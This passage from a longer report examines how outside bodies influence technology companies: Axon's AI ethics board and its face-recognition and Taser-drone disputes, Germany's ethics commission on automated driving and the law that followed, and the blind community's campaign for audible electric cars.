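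A notice clause also has little effect if the employer ignores it. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, the journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit terms on AI. It also reports that unionised reporters at the news organisation Politico took management's use of AI to arbitration, where a neutral outsider makes a binding ruling. Politico had published AI-generated summaries of live political events and offered subscribers a tool that wrote reports. Both the summaries and the reports contained errors. In late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that the company had broken its contract, which required 60 days' notice and human oversight. But the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared, too late for advance notice to give the reporters any influence over the tools before their release.

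## Axon's ethics board and police technology

Politico's reporters could take their employer to an arbitrator because they had a contract. Members of an ethics board usually have no such recourse. If the company ignores their advice, they can complain in public or resign. Axon's ethics board is one of the best-documented tests of what such a board can achieve. Axon is an American company that makes Taser stun guns and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. It sells to police forces, so the people officers film or shock have no influence over it as customers.

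### An advisory board with early access

Axon set up its AI ethics board in April 2018 to advise on AI products while they were still in development. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's job was to guide the company, "not to formally approve particular products". The eleven members came from AI research, law, policing, privacy and civil-liberties work. Axon chose the first members and later added people they suggested. Each could receive $15,000 a year, though some refused the fees or gave them to charity. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, ran the meetings. Its director, law professor Barry Friedman, also sat on the board and later chaired it.

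The board had no veto, but Axon promised to involve it as early as possible. Like Kaiser's unions, the members valued early involvement because changes cost less then. In return, they signed agreements not to discuss products in development until Axon made them public, and never to discuss products that Axon dropped.

Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates Axon invited declined to join the board, partly because of the secrecy. Government Technology's *If Facial Recognition Comes to Body Cameras How Will Government Respond* reported that 42 civil-rights groups, privacy groups and others wrote to the board with their concerns in its first month. Upturn's *Letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board on Face Recognition* warned that an ethics process would "have no legitimacy" unless it centred on people from the most heavily policed communities. A year later the board had "at least one"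 member from such a community.

Early access let the board's members argue with the people designing the products. Axon at first said that it could not dictate how police forces used its equipment. The board replied that Axon could at least build products that were hard to misuse and easy to audit, and that it should treat the public, not the police, as its real customer. In one case, though, members learned of a product only shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it. Axon then began sending briefings in advance.

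### Face recognition on body cameras

Face-matching software compares a face in a video with a list of known faces, so a body camera could in principle alert an officer that a passer-by is wanted. In June 2019 the board concluded that the technology was not reliable enough to justify this use. The members wrote that it should be far more accurate, and work equally well across races, ethnicities and genders, before anyone deployed it. They also wanted evidence of a benefit and an open, democratic decision in any place that adopted it.

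The members preferred to discuss false positives and false negatives rather than "accuracy", for reasons a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that cameras scan 10,000 faces, and 20 of them belong to people on a watch list. The software spots 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one percent of everyone else. It classifies about 99 percent of the faces correctly, yet about 100 of its 118 alerts point to the wrong person. If that one percent rate were twice as high for one ethnic group, innocent people in that group would be twice as likely to be wrongly flagged.

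Axon accepted the advice on the day the board published it, according to the Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). But Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, promised only that the company would not sell face matching on body cameras "at this time", as quoted in Complex's *Taser Company Axon Isn't Down With Cops Using Facial Recognition Tech*. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that Axon could still sell it later, and called for legislation.

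Axon probably gave up little by making the promise in 2019. Smith had said in 2018 that face recognition was "under active consideration", but in August of that year he told investors it was not yet accurate enough, as Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reported. The board's report records Axon's assurance that no employee was working on face matching for a product. Legislators were also considering restrictions. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on Axon's Decision to Ban Facial Recognition on Body Cameras* mentions a Californian bill to ban the technology on police cameras and a Massachusetts bill to halt government use of it.

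Axon took other advice too. It withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected, and created a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). When Axon decided to sell cameras that read number plates, the board called for regulation of the whole industry. Axon went ahead but agreed to change how it deployed them, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. The social-media tool is the most interesting case because Axon gave up something it had already developed, but neither Axon nor the board has published what the tool was worth.

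### The vote on Taser drones

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it planned to build a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes how the board spent more than a year on the idea. The board considered only the use that its members found most persuasive, which was against an armed person. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer in that situation often has to choose between getting dangerously close and using a gun. A flying Taser might give the officer another option.

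In May 2022, Axon's ethics board voted eight to four against a police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board had first designed the safest trial it could, and members voted on the assumption that Axon would adopt every safeguard. A human would always control the weapon, and the Taser would stay locked until a supervisor approved the shot. Officers would have to be at the scene. Local lawmakers would have to authorise the drones, the police would publish a report after each use, and Axon would be able to disable the drones of any force that misused them.

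The evidence on ordinary Tasers partly supported both sides. A study of Chicago's police found that officers with Tasers used force 10 percent more often overall and fired their guns no less often, although the use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found 23 percent more use of force on shifts with Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have signed up for Tasers first. Neither study covered drones. Some members also feared that officers would find it easier to hurt people they saw as figures on a screen.

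Friedman told The Record that some members could not get past the variation among 18,000 American police agencies, saying "we couldn't trust the overall variance in policing". This objection was about Axon's customers, so no change to the drone could fully meet it. Smith said the former police chiefs on the board supported the proposal. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago, also voted for the trial, so the board did not simply split between police and their critics.

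### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. A week later an Axon employee emailed Friedman that the company would announce Taser drones as an answer to school shootings. Protocol's *It scares the living daylights out of a lot of us* (2022) reports that the board had about 48 hours to respond. Friedman says he begged Smith not to go public without consulting the board, which Axon's principles required.

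Smith announced the plan on 2 June. Axon's press release mentioned the board's earlier opposition, but only after about 1,200 words. Under the plan, schools and other public places would install drones in advance, along with cameras that streamed live video. The board had never considered this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant live surveillance. It also doubted that the drones would work, since gunmen shut themselves in classrooms. According to Friedman, Axon responded by proposing to cut holes in the doors.

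On 6 June nine of the twelve members resigned, including Jordan-McBride, who had voted for the narrower trial. They wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time the company had also bypassed its commitment to consult them. Axon said the same day that it was halting the project, according to The Star's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as nine on ethics board resign*. Smith said that he had meant to start a conversation and that the response had given him a deeper appreciation of the issues.

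Smith's case for the drone deserves consideration because American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* quotes a reply to shareholders in which Axon estimated that officers could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 percent of fatal police shootings, which would be at least 570 deaths a year. But the estimate doesn't account for whether the drone would have arrived in time and worked, and Axon did not share its analysis when The Markup asked. The Chicago result also suggests that officers may use a new weapon in addition to their guns. A well-run trial could have tested this, which is the best argument for holding one, as four board members wanted.

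Smith also defended the board's lack of power. He wrote that he had set it up to hear from people sceptical of the police. If it could overrule the company, he argued, he would have to balance it with people with the opposite view, which would defeat its purpose. This is a reasonable argument against giving a veto to an unelected panel, but it doesn't explain why Axon broke its promise to consult the panel.

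### What Axon did next

Axon announced a replacement, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation* lists 15 members from the United States and Britain, mostly community advocates and academics. Two have been in prison, and another lost a son to gun violence. The new council therefore includes more of the people the 2018 letter's signatories wanted Axon to hear from. But it reviews only "a limited number" of early-stage products a year, and The Markup reported in 2023 that an Axon executive vice president led it. The Markup also found that Axon's website no longer had the old board's reports and had none from the new council, though Axon later posted a council report for 2023.

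The halt to the drone project did not last long. In January 2023 Smith announced partnerships with several drone companies at Axon's conference in Las Vegas, and in July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. That September a spokesman told The Markup that Axon was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale. In November 2026 Axon agreed to become the only distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones*). Selling drones to the police is not the same as arming the drones, but a company with thousands of drones in service would find it easier to add a weapon later.

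Axon's first field trial of face recognition began in December 2025, when about 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada, started testing it on their body cameras. According to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, the software looked for 7,065 people, 724 with serious criminal warrants and the rest with police warnings such as "violent or assaultive". Officers on the street did not learn of any matches, which trained colleagues reviewed later. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial "early-stage field research" rather than a launch. He argued that the software had become much more accurate, that its oversight rules were clearer and that Axon would rather miss a wanted person than flag an innocent one.

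The conditions that the first board set in 2019 offer a way to judge the trial.

| The board's condition | What happened in Edmonton |
|---|---|
| Far greater accuracy, equal across groups | Axon said accuracy had improved, but acknowledged that distance, lighting and angle can affect it more for darker-skinned people |
| Evidence of a benefit | The trial tested whether the system worked, and Friedman asked Axon to disclose its earlier evaluations |
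| An open, democratic decision | The police commission reviewed the plan in September 2025 and did not object, while Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's assessment on launch day |

Friedman told the Associated Press that a pilot was "a great idea" but that this one lacked transparency and accountability. The privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, said the police should have waited for her office's review because the law makes no exception for pilots. The police replied that they only had to submit an assessment, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from its new council but did not say what they were.

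A fault stopped the trial's facial matching for a week, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*, and the police asked for three more weeks. In April 2026 the commission's chair still expected a police report before any further step, and Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) noted that the privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project. Kate Robertson, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026), called the project probably the riskiest police surveillance program of its kind she had seen in Canada.

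On 24 October 2026 Axon (2026) announced a new camera, the Body 5, with 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models. The more expensive version has a lens for scanning driving licences. Axon also announced software that looks for signs of conflict in live video and alerts a person, who decides whether to send help. Axon did not list face recognition among the features, but said the extra power would support AI tools it has yet to develop. In the same announcement, Axon cited the "independent" ethics council as a key part of responsible innovation.

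### Delay or borrowed credibility

Axon went more than six years after the board's report without putting face matching on police cameras in the field. The board was probably not the only reason for the delay. Smith already doubted the technology, and public protest led large technology companies to stop selling face recognition to the police. Motorola Solutions, Axon's closest competitor, says that it too can add face recognition to body cameras but has chosen not to use it to proactively identify people. Axon's example may have influenced Motorola, but Axon would probably have waited for some years even without a board.

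The board's clearest contribution was to turn Smith's private judgement about timing into a public promise with published reasons. When the Edmonton trial began, the law professor Gideon Christian could cite the board's findings and ask what had changed, and Axon had to explain itself, though it didn't have to stop the trial.

Several facts support the more cynical view, that the board lent Axon credibility until the company had something to lose by following its advice. Axon followed the board on face recognition when it had no face recognition product to lose. It overrode the board on the Taser drone, which Friedman described as one of Smith's dreams. The rule for choosing between designs A and B predicts this pattern, since a board that can only advise can do little to penalise a company for ignoring it. Axon also continued to mention an ethics council in its publicity after most of the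 first board had resigned.

But the members could also withdraw any credibility they lent Axon, and this was their main leverage. The board's eight-to-four vote against the drone did not stop the project, which halted only after the board had condemned it publicly and most of the members had resigned. No one can say how much the resignations contributed, because the plan had also drawn widespread criticism that week, and EFF, where one of the nine who resigned was a lawyer, had urged people to challenge Smith in an online question session. The members could resign only once, and within about seven months Smith was promoting police drones again.

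The case meets the first two of the three checks, since the board changed a requirement and the cameras Axon sold matched it for six years. Whether the public fared better is unknown, because nobody can count how many mistaken stops the change prevented. If Smith is right about police shootings, stopping the drone also led to more deaths.

### Other companies' boards

Google's outside council on AI ethics was much shorter-lived than Axon's board. Google announced the eight-member council in March 2019. More than 2,000 employees petitioned to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it and before it had met. Google had chosen the members without first deciding whom they should represent,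 which was also the complaint against Axon's board.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has gone furthest in giving outsiders binding power. Its Oversight Board can overrule the company on whether individual posts stay up, but Meta can reject the board's advice on policy. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and reduced its use of automated systems to find milder violations. In April the board criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily" and for not saying publicly whether it had first assessed their effects on human rights. As at Axon, the outsiders had more influence over small decisions than over a change of direction that mattered to the chief executive.

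OpenAI appointed eight experts to a council on well-being and AI in October 2025, and said it remained responsible for its own decisions. On the same day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would soon offer erotica to adults who had verified their age. The council therefore had little chance to advise as a body before the company publicly committed itself.

### Which powers made a difference

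The ethics board's publications had the most lasting effect at Axon. The company made a public commitment within a day of the face-recognition report, and critics of the Edmonton trial were still citing the report's findings six years later. But confidentiality agreements limited what members could publish. The nine former members could publish their reasons for opposing the Taser drone only because Smith had already announced it.

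Early access probably mattered as well, but its successes are hard for outsiders to see because Axon could drop an idea without the public ever hearing of it. Resignation had a quick but brief effect. Independence made both publication and resignation more effective, since the members had other careers and did not need Axon's fees. A council under an Axon vice president seems unlikely to have published a report like the one in 2019.

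Only Axon itself had a veto, so the case can't show what a board veto would have achieved. Four board members favoured a trial, which suggests that a veto might have blocked a useful product. A veto might also have led Axon to appoint a more compliant board from the start, much as Smith warned.

Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". California enacted the 2019 bill, but only as a three-year ban that expired at the start of 2023, nearly three years before the Edmonton trial began.

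## Germany's ethics commission and the rules for driverless cars

In 2016 Germany's transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an ethics commission to write guidelines for automated driving. It presented twenty rules in June 2017, when no manufacturer was yet selling a driverless car in the country, and parliament later made some of its advice law. Axon, by contrast, could overrule its ethics board because nobody outside the company required it to follow the board's advice.

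### Fourteen members and twenty rules

The transport ministry (BMVI) report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) lists the commission's fourteen members. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it. The others were three more lawyers, two philosophers, a computer scientist, an expert in technology assessment, the president of the national engineering academy, a Catholic bishop, one senior manager each from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the country's largest motoring club and of its consumer federation. Trade unions, disabled people's organisations and groups for cyclists or pedestrians had no seats. Nine outside experts spoke to the commission in January 2017, including a director of the car industry's association, but none came from those organisations.

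The members split into five working groups, one of which dealt with unavoidable harm, and met five times in full session. They also took test drives in experimental cars. Their role was consultative, since the minister could have shelved the report. The government adopted an action plan on 23 August 2017 to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

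Most of the rules concern ordinary safety and control. The state should license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, and the cars should drive defensively enough that emergencies seldom arise. The commission had doubts about any law forcing people to use such cars. Users should decide what happens to data from their cars. It must always be clear whether the person or the system is driving, and the system should almost never have to hand back control abruptly.

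### When somebody will be hurt

Three of the twenty rules cover crashes that the car can no longer prevent. Under rule 7, the car must accept damage to property or animals if this can spare a person. The commission recognised that such damage might cause wider harm, such as an oil spill from a struck road tanker or a power cut across a city. It kept the rule because it thought engineers could implement it and it would prevent most of the harm, whereas they could not yet implement a subtler one.

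Rule 9 forbids any distinction between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. It also forbids a car to "offset" victims against one another, which is hard to reconcile with its provision that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general "may be justifiable".

Suppose a car's brakes fail and it will hit either five people ahead or one person at the side, and each of the six is equally likely to be in any of the six places. A program that steers towards the single person cuts everyone's chance of being hit from five in six to one in six, so all six would have reason to agree to it beforehand. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk although it harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

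The commission noted that the argument works only if the program lowers the risk for everyone equally. Someone who usually walks alone on the pavement will more often be the bystander than one of the five. The commission therefore refused to let a car kill a bystander to save others. It followed a 2006 judgment in which the Constitutional Court held that the state may not shoot down a hijacked plane full of innocent passengers. If all six people are already in danger and the car can only choose how many to save, saving the most seemed reasonable to the commission, but its members could not agree on this case and asked for further study.

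The commission's members were also uneasy about who makes the decision. In one of their examples, a car on a hillside road comes upon children playing, and the only way to miss them is to go over the cliff. A human driver would choose whether to risk his own life, but in an automated car a programmer would have chosen for him, perhaps years earlier. The commission concluded that nobody is obliged to give up his life for others merely because he is riding in a car, and that people who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who had no part in it. These principles don't settle the hillside case. In Rule 8, the commission accepted that no program can settle such cases beyond ethical dispute, and proposed an independent public agency to learn from accidents. Rule 10 moves accountability from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the authorities.

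### What parliament adopted

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 was the first national framework for Level 4 vehicles, according to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022). (Christoph Lütge had been one of the commission's two philosophers.) A Level 4 car drives itself only under set conditions, without anyone on board watching the road. The act confines it to an area that the authorities have approved.

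Such a car must have an accident-avoidance system that aims to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system "does not provide for further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics". Kirchmair (2023), whose translation this is, shows in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that parliament put rule 7 into the act almost directly, but rule 9 only in part. It included the ban on ranking people but left out the ban on offsetting victims, and it didn't require cars to save the greater number either. Kirchmair suspects that parliament was silent on these points because the commission itself disagreed.

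A 2022 regulation added that a car must not rank the safety of other road users and bystanders below that of its occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule". A Mercedes representative had reportedly said that the company's cars would protect their occupants first, though Daimler later said that the press had misquoted him.

The same regulation, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), implements the act's clause by requiring a car to detect people, animals and objects around it, predict how they will move, weigh the risks to all of them, and brake or swerve accordingly. Manufacturers must give the licensing authority access to software and algorithms on request. An inspector could therefore check whether a program uses a pedestrian's estimated age, which no one could do from a company's published principles.

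Parliament followed rule 10 on accountability less closely. It created a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the car off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. But the car's registered keeper still has to compensate victims, normally through an insurer. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, this protects victims well. Insurers who then try to recover the money from the manufacturer often fail, because faults in software are hard to prove. The consumer federation vzbv, whose chairman had sat on the commission, objected to the government's bill because it thought liability for both the driving system and its supervision would be too much for private owners.

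### What the public wanted

While the commission was meeting, a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was putting similar cases to the public. Their website, the Moral Machine, showed visitors pairs of imaginary crashes and asked which the car should choose. The car might have to kill either an elderly man on the crossing or a girl in the passenger seat. More than two million people took part, and the team published the results in 2018. The three strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old.

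| The car must choose between | Moral Machine | Commission (2017) | Act and regulation (2021–2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person and an animal | The person | The person | The person |
| Five people and one | The five | Never sacrifice a bystander; no agreement if all six are already in danger | No rule |
| A child and a pensioner | The child | No distinction | No distinction |
| A passenger and a pedestrian | The pedestrian, by a small margin | No duty of self-sacrifice, but no sacrificing people who took no part in the risk | The pedestrian must not rank lower |

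If Dobrindt had adopted the survey's answers on age, Germany would have the opposite rule, and its cars would have to estimate people's ages and hit older people to spare younger ones.

There are good reasons to doubt that the survey represents public opinion. Its participants were volunteers, mostly college-educated men in their twenties and thirties, so pensioners had little say on whether a car should spare the young over the old. The preference for the young was also much weaker in East Asia than in Latin America. In addition, the website made people choose between the two. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating both equally in 2020, most people chose it. Part of the disagreement between the ethicists and the public may therefore come from how the researchers asked the question.

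Even if everyone really did favour the young, they would be favouring less protection for some people than for others. Constitutions exist partly to stop majorities from imposing that, and the commission included many lawyers, who were likely to raise this objection.

The survey is harder to dismiss on whether to save the greater number, because most studies find the same preference and the commission was divided. Kirchmair argues that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid programming cars to save as many people as possible, and may even favour it. In traffic, the program would be choosing between probabilities of injury, which is different from deliberately shooting down a plane. Kirchmair later wrote a book on the subject with Norbert Paulo. *Enter Technico*, a review of the book (Hölzer, 2025), quotes its conclusion that "we the people have to decide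 who to save". The six-person example gives this view some support, but the lone pedestrian, who gains less from the policy than others do, would still have a complaint.

### From dilemmas to risk

The European Union's expert group on driverless vehicles avoided much of this dispute by treating crash dilemmas as extreme cases of the way cars distribute risk all the time. The group made twenty recommendations in the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020). It did not recommend building the preferences from the Moral Machine survey into cars, although its chair, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the survey's creators.

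A car that gives a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic, which shifts a little danger from the cyclist to other people. *Elements of Legislation for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Romanova, 2024) quotes the group as saying that a car's behaviour in a dilemma could count as ethical if it "emerges organically from a continuous statistical distribution of risk". It also quotes the group's advice that cars should adapt to vulnerable road users rather than expect them to adapt to the cars. The group also wanted passengers to have better options than a "take it or leave it" user agreement. Manufacturers were free to ignore all of this advice.

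Engineers at the Technical University of Munich then wrote a program that follows it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) describe the program, a motion planner that chooses a car's path and speed, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. Their work builds on an earlier paper co-written by Lütge, a member of the commission, so the commission's thinking reached the engineers through him as well as through the law.

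At each moment the planner generates many possible paths. For every path and every person nearby, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected harm, which is rated from 0 to 1. It calculates the harm from the speeds and masses, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It does not use age or sex. Mass matters a great deal. If a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist who weighs 100 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 32 kilometres an hour, the cyclist's speed changes by 30 kilometres an hour and the car's by only 2.

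The planner then adds up the cost of each path. Comfort and travel time count, but so do four terms about risk:

- the average risk to everyone involved;
- the average difference in risk between any two people, so that nobody bears far more than the rest;
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount for risk to people who are themselves responsible for the danger.

An invented example shows how the terms interact. A car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches. If it passes close to the cyclist, it has a 2 percent chance of hitting him with a harm of 0.6, so his risk is 0.012. If it passes further out, the cyclist's risk falls to 0.003, but the passenger and the oncoming driver each face a 3 percent chance of a crash with a harm of 0.2, which is a risk of 0.006 each.

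| Risk per thousand | Close to the cyclist | Further out |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | 12 | 3 |
| Passenger | 1 | 6 |
| Oncoming driver | 1 | 6 |
| Average risk | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Average difference between two people | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| Sum of the last two rows | 12.0 | 7.0 |

A planner that protects only its passenger would pass close to the cyclist, as would one that minimises only total risk. Once the planner also counts the difference in risk between people, the wider path scores clearly better. The worst possible harm is 0.6 on both paths, so that term doesn't affect the choice, and nobody here has done anything wrong. The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk, and if both ways of overtaking exceeded it, the car would have to stay behind the cyclist.

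The result depends on how much weight each term gets. With the figures above, giving equality a sixteenth of the weight of average risk is enough to change the car's path, but in other situations the path would be more sensitive to the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all the terms equally in their tests and wrote that society should set the real values. German law requires a weighing of risks but does not set the weights either. Unless a regulator sets them, a manufacturer's engineers will have to decide how much extra danger a passenger should bear to protect a cyclist.

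The discount for responsibility is meant to discourage people from stepping in front of cars they know will stop, but it is especially questionable. Children run into the road more often than adults, so the discount could give them less protection even though the program never uses their age. The designers also admit that the planner can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for his life.

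They tested the planner, without this discount, in 2,000 simulated traffic situations. Among the hundred highest risks in each group, pedestrians and cyclists faced considerably less danger than with a selfish planner, while the car's own risk was about the same. This is encouraging, but partly expected, because the planner was scored on the same risk estimate it minimises. In the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists fared similarly under both planners, though there were few crashes to compare and the simulated road users did not react to the car.

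### Are such dilemmas worth the attention?

Many engineers think the debate is a distraction. Holstein (2018), in *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars*, calls the usual dilemma, in which a car must kill either a group or a bystander, "grossly misleading". The thought experiment allows only bad answers, whereas engineers can look for better ones. In this view, the important moral choices are more mundane, such as whether to fit cheap cameras that work poorly in rain or an expensive laser sensor that works well.

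Speed is another such choice. A car braking hard, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 kilometres an hour and just over 4 metres from 30. A lower speed near a school would prevent many emergencies that no crash rule could resolve well.

The commission can fairly reply that it agreed, since it put prevention first and only three of its rules deal with unavoidable harm. Kirchmair adds that even very rare situations will occur if millions of cars drive enough kilometres, and that somebody will have programmed the response, deliberately or not. The Munich planner suggests a stronger reply, because the weights that would determine what the car does in a crash also determine how much room it gives a cyclist every day. This supports having rules about sharing risk, but it is weak support for surveys about whether to run over a doctor or a homeless man.

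The criticism is stronger on jobs and access. *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) includes disruption of the labour market and the involvement of everyone affected in its list of ethical requirements. None of the German commission's twenty rules mentions employment, and its report mentions lost jobs mainly in an aside about electronic lifts. The commission welcomed the prospect of more mobility for people who can't drive, but made no rule requiring cars to be accessible to them. A drivers' union or a disabled people's organisation would probably have raised both subjects early.

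### Whether any car drives differently

Nobody has measured whether cars on German roads behave differently because of the commission's rules. In its 2021 bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*, the federal government (Bundesregierung) wrote that it wanted to move driverless vehicles from trials into regular operation. But on 27 April 2026, almost five years after the bill became law, the licensing authority told parliament's research service that no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit, so at that point there were no driverless cars in regular service to measure.

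The authority had approved about 250 vehicles for testing Level 3 or Level 4 functions, and around 15 trials of self-driving buses and shuttles were under way. Mercedes and Volkswagen both aimed to put robotaxis into service for business customers in 2026.

At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. Two such systems had approval, one from Mercedes for speeds up to 95 kilometres an hour and one from BMW for up to 60. Each cost around 6,000 euros extra. In early 2026 both companies announced they were dropping them, reportedly because the systems were expensive and few customers wanted them. An earlier part of the law, from 2017, covers these cars and does not contain the clause on unavoidable harm.

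The research service found that studies and companies mostly attribute the slow start to the lack of common international rules, which makes it hard to sell enough cars to cover the costs. The European Union still allowed Level 4 cars only in small series of up to 1,500 a year. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asked in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) for permits valid across the Union. It also wanted companies to be able to extend a service to neighbouring streets without what amounts to a new approval each time.

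The commission therefore passes the first of the three checks more clearly than most groups with only an advisory role. Its ban on ranking people is now a binding requirement, although the constitution might well have led parliament to the same rule without the commission. The second and third checks cannot be made until there are enough driverless cars on German roads. Researchers could then measure how much room the cars leave for cyclists and how early they slow down near children, and compare them with human drivers and with driverless cars in other countries. However, a manufacturer might use the same software everywhere, which would make it difficult to tell whether the German rules had changed all its cars or none.

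## Disabled people's organisations, driverless taxis and delivery robots

Germany's ethics commission had no member from a disabled people's organisation, and such organisations have no right to a say at the companies that build driverless cars and delivery robots. They have mostly lobbied for laws, advised companies that would listen, and complained in public when a machine got in someone's way.

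The best-documented success of disabled people's organisations concerns electric and hybrid cars with human drivers. It is a useful precedent because the campaigners won a precise requirement, and crash records give some evidence of whether it helped.

### Making quiet cars audible

Blind pedestrians cross roads by listening to the traffic. In November 2003 a friend offered to show Deborah Kent Stein, a blind writer, how quiet his new Toyota Prius was. She waited at the kerb and eventually asked when he was going to start, but he had already driven to the end of the block, reversed past her and come back. *Belling the Cat* (Stein, 2011) describes how the National Federation of the Blind (NFB), an American membership organisation, spent the next seven years getting a law passed.

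At first hardly anybody was interested. Carmakers did not answer the NFB's messages or attend a conference it held in 2006. The head of a consumer-safety group asked how many people had died, and said the campaign would fail without casualties. Some NFB members were uneasy too, because they had always argued that blind people should learn to cope with the world as it was. But the conference produced a workable demand when an acoustical engineer pointed out that the law set a maximum sound level for vehicles and could also set a minimum.

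In April 2007 the NFB finally met members of the Society of Automotive Engineers, who took an interest in the problem. The engineers advised the campaigners to ask for usable sound instead of "noise", which car engineers try to eliminate. Meanwhile, NFB members got bills introduced in several states. No state passed a sound requirement, but carmakers dreaded having to meet a different standard in each one. The bills raised the expected cost of continuing to make silent cars, and a single national rule began to look attractive. In May 2010 the NFB, another blind people's organisation and two carmakers' associations agreed on a text. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 379 votes to 30. President Obama signed the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act on 4 January 2011.

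The act left the details to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which had until January 2014 to set the standard but did not publish it until December 2016. The minimum sound levels, listed in *The Sound of Success* (Paré, 2017), start at 44 decibels, slightly louder than a quiet library, for a hybrid or electric car that is stopped or moving at less than 10 kilometres an hour. They rise in steps to 62 decibels, about the level of conversation, at 30 kilometres an hour. Above that speed, the tyres and the wind make enough sound by themselves.

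Carmakers had argued that a stationary car was harmless. The NFB replied that a blind person deciding whether to cross needs to know that a car is waiting at the junction. Paré (2017) recounts in *Progress on the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act* that NHTSA sided with the NFB on this, except for parked cars, and gave drivers no switch to turn the sound off. But it dropped its proposal that the pitch should rise as a car speeds up, which the NFB had wanted, and exempted motorcycles and heavy lorries. It later moved the deadline for full compliance to September 2020 (Tire Review), nearly 17 years after Stein's test at the kerb.

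### Whether the sound prevented injuries

In 2009 NHTSA found that hybrids were twice as likely as other cars to hit pedestrians at low speeds. A larger study in 2011 put the added risk at 35 percent, and NHTSA's *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016) put it at 18 percent. These studies did not all count the same crashes, but the problem looked considerably smaller when NHTSA issued the rule than it had when Congress voted.

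NHTSA assumed that quietness caused most of the excess. It expected the sound to prevent 2,390 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists over the lifetime of model year 2020 cars. The sound would cost about $79 a car, or $42 million in total, which is roughly $17,500 per injury avoided. NHTSA counted no benefit from fully electric cars, because it thought their makers would have installed sounds without a law. Leaving them out may understate the campaign's effect, since carmakers had been discussing the problem with the NFB for years.

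The best figures from before and after a sound requirement come from Britain, where new models of hybrid and electric cars have needed a warning sound since July 2019. In *Comparing pedestrian safety between electric and internal combustion engine vehicles*, Wadud (2025) calculated the number of pedestrians hurt or killed per unit of distance the cars drove.

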